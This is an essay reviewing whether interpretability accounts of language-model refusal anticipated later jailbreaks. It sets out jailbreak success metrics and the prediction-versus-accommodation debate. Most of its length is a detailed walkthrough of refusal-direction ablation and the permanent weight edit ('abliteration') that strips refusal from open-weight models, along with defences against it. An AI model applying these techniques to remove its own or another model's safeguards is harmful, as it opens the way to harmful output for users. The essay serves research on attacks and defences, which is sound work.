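# Whether mechanistic accounts of refusal anticipated the jailbreaks that later succeeded

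## Refusal, jailbreaks and what would count as anticipating one

A chat model is a large language model tuned to hold a conversation. It refuses when it declines a request, usually with a stock apology. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, defamation and other harms. A jailbreak is an input or an intervention that makes the model comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse.

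Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find out what happens in a model when it refuses. Other researchers have kept finding jailbreaks and measuring how often they work. People who understand how refusal works ought to have some idea of how it will fail. Because the papers are dated, readers can check whether the interpretability researchers anticipated the jailbreaks that later worked.

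### How a chat model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model will continue almost any text, whether a recipe or a ransom note. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, turns it into an assistant. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that deployed models go through several rounds of fine-tuning, which aim to make them follow ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones.

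"Refusal training" is any fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Some developers fine-tune on example answers, so that the model learns to imitate written refusals. Others use preference optimisation, in which people or another model compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred answer more probable. The 13 open chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied include models trained each way.

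Such training leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, collects evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to existing mechanisms, and that it can mask a capability in a way that simple changes undo. The model can therefore still produce the harmful answer, and jailbreaks depend on this because they rarely teach it anything new.

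### Tokens, layers and activations

A model that receives a request first cuts it into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to every vector, in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position by itself. Arditi and colleagues write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, so that one layer does this:

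$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. It may always choose the most probable token or sample one according to the probabilities. If it samples, the same request can be refused on one run and answered on another.

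Attention at each token covers only that token and the ones before it, so an activation carries no information about later tokens. The place to look for a decision about a whole request is therefore after its last word. Chat models wrap each request in fixed markers, and Arditi and colleagues concentrate on the activations at the markers that follow the request, where the model has processed the whole question but has not begun the answer.

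An activation typically consists of thousands of numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that moving the point in one direction makes its content more "French" or more "humorous". An internal account of refusal is a similar claim, that the difference between refusing and complying lies in particular directions, layers or token positions. Researchers can test the claim by changing the activation and seeing how the answer changes, which provides stronger evidence than a correlation.

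### Who can reach the activations

Only some attackers can make such changes. White-box access means access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and through them to its activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. A white-box attacker can edit the weights, overwrite activations, or compute which small change to an input would most raise the chance of a given answer. They can also remove the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede the conversation, as Arditi and colleagues point out when they discuss how to compare attacks fairly. Black-box access means that the attacker can only send and read text, like an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot.

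White-box work on an open model can produce prompts to try on a closed one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such transfer attacks, which the attacker builds on one system and then tries on another, from direct attacks, which the attacker builds on the target itself. White-box access can also help the defender. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says it is reasonable to assume that developers may have white-box access where users do not. A developer that uses this access to attack its own model and fails has therefore learned something about what users could do.

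An attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack specifically for it, which is called an adaptive attack. A defence that has been tested only against older attacks has not yet been tested against an adaptive one.

### How researchers count a success

The usual score for a jailbreak is its attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules that the attack drew a harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. In the notation of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, slightly simplified,

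$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

$q_i$ is one of $n$ harmful requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to it on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's ruling, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A request counts as broken if the judge rules any of up to $K$ answers a success.

Repeating an attack can greatly raise its chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$, that chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for ninety, even though the attack itself is unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 2-7B, using 50 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. When they sent each request once, no judge flagged any answer as harmful. They then sampled 100 answers to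 each unchanged request at an ordinary randomness setting. A language-model judge flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and a keyword rule counted all 50 requests as broken.

Budgets can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. On another model, Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewording the request beat one that wraps it in nested fiction by 32 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method at most five candidate answers, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. They also changed the number of separate searches, so the answer limit alone may not explain the reversal, but the first comparison by itself would have misled readers about which weakness was larger.

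The simplest automated judge searches a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without them as compliance, even if it is nonsense. Arditi and colleagues therefore report both a refusal score, based on a list of phrases, and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content. An attack can eliminate the refusal phrases and still produce little harmful content.

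Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on requests of a certain kind, under certain conditions, by a certain criterion of harm. The judge is only a stand-in for that criterion, and often a poor one. Two ASRs can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimates its quantity well. Their analogy for an invalid comparison is a drug trial that sets two-year survival under the new treatment against three-year survival under the old. Jailbreak papers fairly often make a similar mistake when they compare a best-of-many score with a single-attempt score. A forecast about a jailbreak is therefore only as definite as the measurement it refers to, so predicting that an attack will work means little unless the judge and the number of tries are specified.

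### The hope placed in internal evidence

Testing covers only the prompts that somebody thought to test. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that developers can put filters on a model but can find a jailbreak only by chance or by searching for it. If they could look inside the model, he wrote, they might be able to "systematically block all jailbreaks". His long-run aim is a "brain scan" that would, with high probability, find a wide range of faults in a model, including vulnerability to jailbreaks. He gave 2027 as Anthropic's target for interpretability that reliably detects most problems, but said the brain scan might take five to ten years to mature.

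*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January of the same year, is more specific. It says that understanding the mechanisms of jailbreaking lets researchers "anticipate the means through which a user might bypass existing safeguards", and cites Arditi and colleagues in support. The survey classes this as predicting behaviour in novel situations, but says that prediction is harder than monitoring a model while it runs. It also describes a more ambitious goal of showing that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. That would require substantial progress in breaking networks into parts and describing what the parts do. Mathematical proof for large general models is even further off. Researchers have proved accuracy bounds for a single-layer network on a synthetic task, and even that was very difficult.

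If mechanistic accounts of refusal could anticipate jailbreaks, they would be useful in practice, because developers need arguments about inputs that nobody has tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a document for such arguments, called a safety case, in which the developer explains step by step, with evidence, why the system is safe enough for a particular planned use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. Each one includes objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which it holds, and its reader presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. A developer can argue that a weaker model is unable to cause a catastrophe, but for a more dangerous model it might have to argue that the safeguards work. If refusal is one of those safeguards, the developer would have to show that it works against prompts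 that nobody has written yet.

In November 2024, Anthropic sketched what a safety case based on internal evidence might look like. The hypothetical developer learns a dictionary of features, which are components of the activations that a person can interpret. The developer then monitors the features connected with deception or harmful plans, and validates the method by checking that they fire in three models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. The author judged that none of the sketches in the post fully succeeds. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot version of a real case, on misalignment risks from its current systems. The threat in the 2024 sketch is sabotage by the model itself rather than jailbreaks by users, but an internal argument about jailbreaks would also have to infer from a model's internals that it will behave safely on inputs outside the test set.

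*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey, describes the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as largely untested, and raises the question of whether people could do the same safety tasks equally well without it. For refusal, part of the test has already happened. Researchers published accounts of how particular models refuse requests, attackers then devised inputs that nobody had tried on those models, and the results have been published.

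### Four relations between an account and an attack

An attack can stand in any of four relations to an internal account of refusal.

| Grade | Order of events | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Derived attack | Researchers build the attack from the account, then show that it works | The account has found something that causes refusal |
| Advance prediction, borne out or failed | Someone publishes the statement that a kind of attack will succeed or fail; the test follows | The account reaches, or fails to reach, beyond the data behind it |
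| After-the-fact explanation | The attack works first; an internal account of it follows | The account can be made to fit the attack |
| Missed attack | The account comes first; an attack then succeeds that the account gave no reason to expect | The account does not cover this way of failing |

Each grade applies to one account paired with one attack, because a single paper may contain an attack derived from its account, explain an older attack after the fact, and miss a third that appeared the following month.

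When researchers build an attack from their own account of refusal, they take a real risk, since the attack may not work. But readers usually learn of the claim and the result on the same day, and failed attempts may never be published. A successful attack of this kind is good evidence that the account identifies a cause of refusal, but weaker evidence that it would have helped anyone anticipate attacks that outsiders were about to invent.

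A missed attack also differs from a failed prediction. If an account predicts that a defence will stop a certain kind of attack and the defence fails, that counts against the truth of the account. An account that makes no prediction about that kind of attack may still be true. Both cases can be equally damaging to a safety argument, because the model gives the harmful answer either way.

A paper's date here is the date of its first public version, because authors revise preprints and a revision can include attacks that appeared in the meantime.

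### Prediction and accommodation

An explanation written after a jailbreak may match word for word what a forecaster would have written before it, so why should it count for less? Philosophers of science have argued over this since the nineteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out the debate. In the older usage, a theory predicts a fact if nobody had verified the fact when the theory was built, and accommodates it otherwise. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions "impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill, arguing that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent ground for it, and that we wrongly credit the timing for the support this ground provides.

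Patrick Maher's thought experiment gives the case for prediction. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory $T$ about the hundred tosses, and the same evidence $E$ agrees with it. Almost everyone trusts the forecaster more about toss one hundred. Maher's explanation is that the forecaster probably has a reliable method, $R$, because even a tiny prior probability of that outweighs the chance of 99 lucky guesses:

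$$P(R) \gg \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{99}\big(1-P(R)\big)$$

The factor on the right is about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$. Nothing in the study of jailbreaks comes near such a run. If an account made three predictions, each with an even chance of coming true anyway, the chance of all three succeeding by luck would be one in eight.

Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The two people then seem about equally credible, so the date itself cannot be what matters. The alternating pattern removes our suspicion that the reciter's theory is just a list with one more item added at the end.

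John Worrall argues that facts used to set a theory's free parameters, the values that its core leaves open, do little to support the core itself. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can work it out from the pattern of bright and dark fringes that sodium light makes behind two slits. The fringes then support that particular wavelength, assuming that light is a wave, but they do little to show that light is a wave. A further experiment that agrees with the same wavelength supports the core as well.

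Accounts of refusal have many free parameters. Arditi and colleagues compute a candidate direction for every layer and every token position after the request, then choose the candidate that does best on a set of validation requests, judged partly by how well removing it gets past refusal. Success on those requests is therefore unsurprising. Success on held-out requests is much stronger evidence for their account, and success on a kind of attack that played no part in the work would be stronger still.

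Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober make a similar point about noisy data, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recounts. Someone who knows all the data can adjust a theory to fit the noise, and this is easier when the theory has more adjustable parameters. With thousands of numbers in each activation and a choice of layers and positions, a researcher who looks for an internal difference between the jailbreaks that worked and those that failed is likely to find one, but it may not hold for later jailbreaks.

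Accommodated evidence can still support a hypothesis. Ronald Giere once held that such evidence is worthless, because facts used to build a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson replied with the example of drawing many tickets from an urn, counting the black ones, and hypothesizing that the whole urn has the same proportion. The draws suggested the hypothesis, and they also support it very well. Deborah Mayo's example is a class average computed from the students' own scores, which fits the scores by construction and is also certainly correct. An explanation after the fact can therefore be right, even though it has not yet been tested much. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction.

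Worrall would also object to grading by date. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that confirmation depends on whether the fact was needed to build the theory, not on which came first. Mercury's odd orbit was already known when Einstein explained it, but it supports general relativity because he did not use it to construct the theory. Similarly, suppose a team derives an account of refusal from plain requests alone, then finds that it explains, without adjustment, a jailbreak that has been known for a year. Although this explanation came after the jailbreak, it supports the account nearly as well as a prediction would, and it deserves more credit than an explanation assembled from the jailbreak's own activations.

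The date still matters for two reasons. First, an outsider can seldom establish what a research team had in mind while it worked, and someone who knew about an attack may have shaped an account to fit it without noticing. Second, a developer who offers an internal account as grounds for releasing a model needs to know about the failure before it happens.

### What a real prediction has to do

A statement about jailbreaks counts as a prediction if it was made before the attack, could turn out to be wrong, and names a kind of input or intervention precisely enough that someone else could tell whether a given attack fits.

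The third test, whether a prediction was risky, rules out the most claims. Karl Popper wanted confirmations to count only when they came from risky predictions, ones we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory. For Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. "Someone will find a new jailbreak for this model" meets neither standard. Amodei speaks of a huge number of possible ways to trick a model, and a person with no account of refusal would make the same prediction. A prediction that one named kind of input will work where another will not is risky. So is a prediction that a defence will hold, since a single well-measured attack can refute it.

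If an attack has probability $p$ of succeeding on each attempt at a request, its chance of succeeding at least once in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, which approaches 1 as $K$ grows whenever $p$ is above zero. A forecast that an attack will succeed is therefore almost impossible to get wrong if it leaves $K$ unspecified, and a lenient judge makes it even safer. Both conditions make a forecast of failure more likely to be wrong. Few published accounts specify a judge, a number of attempts and a success threshold, so the practical test is whether requests succeeded clearly more often with the attack than without it, under the same judge and with the same number of attempts.

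### From internal states to prompts

The second test, naming the kind of input, poses a problem specific to internal accounts, which describe activations rather than the words users type. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt into activations, and let $C$ be the set of activation states from which the model goes on to comply. A correct internal account describes all or part of $C$, but an attacker with only a keyboard needs a prompt $t$ for which $f(t)$ falls in $C$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ strings of just twenty tokens, and nobody can tell from a description of $C$ which of them produce activations in it.

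A researcher with white-box access can put a model into states that no prompt produces, because activations vary continuously, while prompts are made of discrete tokens. If setting part of an activation to zero makes the model comply, the experiment shows that the model complies in that state, but not that any prompt can produce the state. It also does not show that every state in which the model complies resembles this one, so an attack may obtain compliance through a mechanism the experiment did not test.

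Anyone with access to a model's weights can search for inputs that suppress refusal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work by Lin and colleagues from 2024 that optimises inputs to reduce the activations' component along a direction known to control refusal. The optimiser finds the text, using a target taken from the internal account of refusal. This narrows the gap between knowing the direction and finding a prompt that suppresses it, both for white-box attackers and, if the prompts transfer, for others. However, the search produces individual strings, and finding one does not show that a whole class of ordinary sentences would have the same effect.

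People who invent jailbreaks think in such classes, for example changing a request's language or grammatical tense. Accounts of activations don't have an entry for "past tense", so to learn where such requests fall in activation space, a researcher has to write some, run the model on them, and look at the activations. But the researcher could have read the model's answers to those requests instead. The internal account saves work only if the researcher can use a few measured examples to learn something about attacks that nobody has run yet.

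## The refusal direction and its removal from open-weight models

An attacker who has a model's weights can set its internal state directly, without finding a prompt that produces it. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations made it refuse far fewer harmful requests. They found such a direction in each of the 13 open models they tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers then made the removal permanent by editing the weights.

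### Finding the direction

The team sampled 128 harmful instructions from three published collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They ran each model on all of them and recorded its activations at every layer, at each of the fixed markers that follow a request. Write $\mu_i^{(l)}$ for the mean activation on the harmful instructions at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ for the mean on the harmless ones. The difference is a candidate refusal direction:

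$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests and leaves whatever the harmful ones share and the harmless ones lack. This difference may have nothing to do with refusal and could instead reflect the idea of danger, or just how the people who compiled the collections wrote. Researchers can only find out by intervening on it in the model and checking whether refusals change.

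A model with 32 layers and five such positions yields 160 candidates, so the team needed a cheap way to compare them. Each model family opens its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot" in Llama-3. They added up the probability $P$ of those tokens at the start of the answer and took the log-odds:

$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Computing the metric takes one pass through the model and no written answer. The researchers tested the candidate directions on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless instructions, looking for the one whose removal lowered the metric most on the harmful ones. Adding the direction also had to raise the metric above zero on harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may simply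 represent the word "I". Removing such a direction would prevent refusals merely by stopping the model from saying "I cannot".

For Llama-3 8B, the selected direction came from a layer a little over a third of the way through the model. Removing it brought the average refusal metric on harmful requests to −9.7, equivalent to a probability of about 0.006% that the answer opens like a refusal. Adding it to harmless requests brought the average to +7.7, or about 99.95%. For Llama-3 70B, removing its direction worked well, but adding it brought the average only to +0.13, or about 53%.

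### Removing it, adding it and editing the weights

Let $\hat r$ be $r$ scaled to length 1. Directional ablation replaces every activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^\top x)$$

In a model with only two numbers in each activation, suppose an activation is $x = (5, 0)$ and the refusal direction is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection $\hat r^\top x$, which measures how much of $x$ lies along $\hat r$, is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$. Subtracting $3\hat r = (1.8, 2.4)$ from $x$ leaves $x' = (3.2, -2.4)$. The new vector has no component along $\hat r$, since $0.6 \times 3.2 - 0.8 \times 2.4 = 0$, and the part of $x$ perpendicular to $\hat r$ is unchanged. Activations in a real model have thousands of dimensions, and the operation still removes only one.

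Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, since otherwise a later layer could write the direction back in. To induce refusal, they added the unscaled $r$ at the one layer it came from:

$$x' = x + r$$

Subtracting $r$ bypasses refusal about as well as ablation does, but it damages the model more. It shifts every activation by the same amount, including those of harmless requests that contain little of the direction. On Llama-3 8B's own responses to harmless instructions, subtraction raised the model's prediction loss from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it to 0.213.

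The weight edit does the same job as ablation once and for all. Each component of the model adds something to the activation by multiplying its own internal vector $t$ by a matrix $W$. The edit replaces that matrix with

$$W' = W - \hat r \hat r^\top W$$

To see why this is equivalent, suppose the activation $x$ has no component along $\hat r$ before the component writes to it, so that $\hat r^\top x = 0$. Ablating straight after the write gives

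$$(x + Wt) - \hat r \hat r^\top (x + Wt) = x + (W - \hat r \hat r^\top W)t = x + W't$$

An attacker can edit the matrix that turns tokens into their first vectors, and every later matrix that writes to the activations, so that none of them adds anything along the refusal direction. Any constant terms that the model adds need the same treatment. The activations then never have a component in that direction, so the edited model behaves just as the original does under ablation. Its owner can save and share it like any other file of weights.

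### What the removal did

In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of answers containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe from 97% to 15%. Adding $r$ to Gemma 7B's activations made it refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

The team compared the weight edit with other jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test with its own judge. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

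| Model | No attack | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

Arditi and colleagues suspect that the Llama-2 rows differ from Qwen's because Llama-2 is more responsive to system prompts. Llama-2's default prompt contains lengthy safety instructions, while Qwen's is one bland sentence, but giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B lowered its attack success rate (ASR) only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B had a mean ASR of 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and the edited Qwen 7B had a mean of 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

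Instructions in the system prompt restored much of Llama-2's safe behaviour after the refusal direction was removed, so the model must have some other way of withholding harmful answers, which the refusal direction does not explain. Developers can't rely on these instructions as a safeguard, because anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the system prompt.

The edited models kept most of their abilities. On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Among the smaller models, the main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. All 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with drops of 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some TruthfulQA questions are similar to those that models refuse to answer. When asked why the government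 lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B denied the premise, while the edited version offered reasons why governments might keep quiet.

### Necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because the model mostly stops refusing without it, and sufficient because adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Both claims are about rates on particular test sets and have exceptions, such as the Llama-2 results with a system prompt.

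If removing one direction disables refusal, that direction is necessary for refusal, but removing other directions may disable it too.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" presents its findings as an existence proof, though readers could easily take its title, and the abstract's mention of a one-dimensional subspace, to mean that there is only one such direction. The discussion section says that the extraction method rests on rules of thumb and that the findings may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. The paper leaves open what the direction means and says it could stand for "harm" or "danger". Whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal is a further question. The paper's analysis of adversarial suffixes covers one suffix on one model.

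They also checked the corresponding base models, which were trained to predict text but had no chat training. In four of them, harmful requests already scored high along the direction taken from the chat version, and harmless requests scored low. Refusal training seems to have built on a representation that already existed, which fits other evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to existing mechanisms.

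### What people already knew

The idea had been around for about a year. Nina Panickssery proposed extracting a linear refusal direction in 2023, and the same year Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso posted their first experiments on Llama-2 7B to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. According to the paper's contribution statement, Obeso found early on that shifting activations could jailbreak a model, and Arditi later discovered that removing one direction was enough. In February 2024, Boyi Wei and colleagues showed that deleting a small set of safety-critical neurons and low-rank parts of the weights made a model less safe but left it useful. So there was already evidence that refusal depended on a small, separable part of the network.

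Fine-tuning is an older way to remove refusal from open-weight models. In 2023 several teams showed that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples was enough, with small losses of ability. Arditi and colleagues repeated this on Llama-3 8B, using 243 harmful requests with harmful answers and about ten minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning worked slightly better than ablation. After fine-tuning, no answer contained a refusal phrase, and Llama Guard 2 rated 8% of answers safe, compared with 15% after ablation.

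Unlike fine-tuning, ablation needs no training run and no examples of harmful answers, only a list of requests. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" estimates the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. It concludes that the method made jailbreaking open-weight models only marginally easier and did not substantially change the risks of releasing weights, which seems fair given how easy fine-tuning already was.

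### Abliterated models and the defences against them

Hobbyists adopted the method under the name "abliteration", which Maxime Labonne helped to popularise in a 2024 blog post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a widely used attack and notes that open-source tools now automate the permanent weight edit.

If a model's refusals depend on one direction, a developer might protect them by spreading refusal over several directions. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal was concentrated in one direction because refusals are short and formulaic. They therefore trained three small models on longer refusals that first describe the topic neutrally, then decline, then explain why. The training set contained 4,289 harmful prompts paired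 with such refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions paired with answers.

The team then recomputed the candidate directions on each retrained model and removed the one that reduced refusals most while leaving the output mostly coherent. On 550 harmful questions, removing the direction cut the refusal rates of the ordinary versions of Llama-2 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B from at least 93% to 20.7%, 15.1% and 13.6%. The retrained versions still refused 92.7%, 90.9% and 96.7% of the questions after the removal.

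These figures somewhat overstate the defence's effectiveness, because the judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, and a garbled answer can pass as safe. After ablation, 89.1% of the retrained Llama-2's answers were coherent, compared with 100% for the ordinary version. On the retrained Qwen2.5 1.5B, ablation nearly doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 26.7 to 49.5. A developer may not mind this damage, since most of it affects the person who ablates the model, but it makes it unclear how much of the measured protection comes from actual refusals.

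Other defences have done less well. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) proposes simulating abliteration during training and teaching the model to stay safe afterwards. This cut the attack success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on an otherwise undefended model. On models that already had another defence, it fell from 80% to 64% in one case and from 76% to 55% in another.

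*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tried to hide the refusal signal by replacing the activations that trigger refusal with random stand-ins and correcting the parts of the model that use them. The defense raised refusal after abliteration by 2.16 points on Llama-3 8B and by 14.70 points on Gemma 2 9B. On Gemma, the rate of harmful output stayed close to the undefended model's, so the extra refusals seem to have improved safety little.

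Brugere and colleagues go after the estimate itself. Abliteration starts from the gap between two averages, so they train the model to shrink that gap relative to the spread around it. With $p$ as the projection of an activation onto the estimated direction, they reduce

$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[p] + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[p]}$$

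If both groups have variance 1 and their means are 4 apart, $d$ is 8. Moving the means to 1 apart lowers $d$ to 0.5, and the groups then overlap heavily. Extra training terms keep the model refusing and answering the same requests as before. Refusal then has to depend on something that removing the estimated direction does not affect.

Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences, including their own, against five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and scored coherence and evasiveness as well as harm. Their method had the best composite score averaged over the eight models, but the benchmark was also their own. It excludes retraining the weights, which they treat as a separate threat. Even a perfect defence against ablation would therefore not stop retraining, which people were already using in 2023.

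### One direction or several

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues challenged the claim that refusal has only one direction. They adjusted a random direction step by step, rather than subtracting averages, until it met three conditions: removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged.

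They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they considered every combination with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two vectors, this region is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is a solid corner. The team calls these regions cones and searched for ones in which every direction controls refusal. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions increased, the weakest directions had much less effect on refusal, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

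Removing one direction can weaken another even when the two are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in the model's later layers, which meant that the two directions might affect the same mechanism. They then looked for directions that keep their full strength when another is removed, and found several. Each succeeded less often than the one before, but still far more often than random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together gave a higher ASR than removing the original difference of means. Removing several differences of means from different layers did not, which suggests that the new directions capture separate parts of refusal.

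Perhaps several independent directions can each be necessary because refusal needs several contributions at once, and losing any one of them can be enough to prevent it. The team trained all the new directions to reproduce harmful answers generated by ablating the original direction. They say that sharing these targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Across the models tested, removing the optimised direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average than removing the difference of means did. Gemma 2 9B's score, for example, fell from 61.1 to 56.7 rather than to 52.8. Part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore come from a crude estimate of the direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

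A year later, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by reason into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. They computed a direction for each category as a difference of means in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. On Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

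Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. Models refused more harmful requests and needlessly refused more harmless ones, though some directions had to be added at greater strength. With the crime direction, Gemma refused 98% of harmful and 66% of harmless requests. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, added at twice the strength, it refused 100% and 66%. The wording of the refusals did vary. That second direction made the model stress that it is not human, while the one for incomplete questions made it say curtly that it was confused.

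Removal gave less consistent results. Joad and colleagues write that removing a safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse, while the model still refused 30% to 50% of ill-posed or impossible ones. But on a pooled test of all the categories, their main safety direction reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 14.1% of Llama's and 12.5% of Qwen's. These results are hard to reconcile, because about two-thirds of the pooled prompts came from content-policy categories. A direction computed from prompts mixed across all 11 categories reversed 81.1% of Gemma's refusals, 69.5% of Llama's and 87.1% of Qwen's. Computing it took only a few dozen harmful prompts, so the variety of prompts seems to matter more than their number.

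These results show that many directions control refusal, not just one, and that a direction estimated from a narrow set of harmful requests may miss most refusals of other kinds. But an attacker needs only one direction that is easy to compute from averages and whose removal disables most refusals. The claim that such a direction exists has held up. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction, the original method was about as effective as their own, and the mixed direction extends the result to kinds of refusal that Arditi and colleagues never studied.

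The wording matters to defenders because someone who believed there was only one direction might train a model to survive its removal and think the defence complete. Newer attacks remove several directions at once, or match the whole distribution of activations on harmful text to that on harmless text. Brugere and colleagues cite one that broke representation rerouting, a defence that trains a model to push its activations on harmful text away from their original values. That defence had withstood the removal of a single direction.

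### The grade

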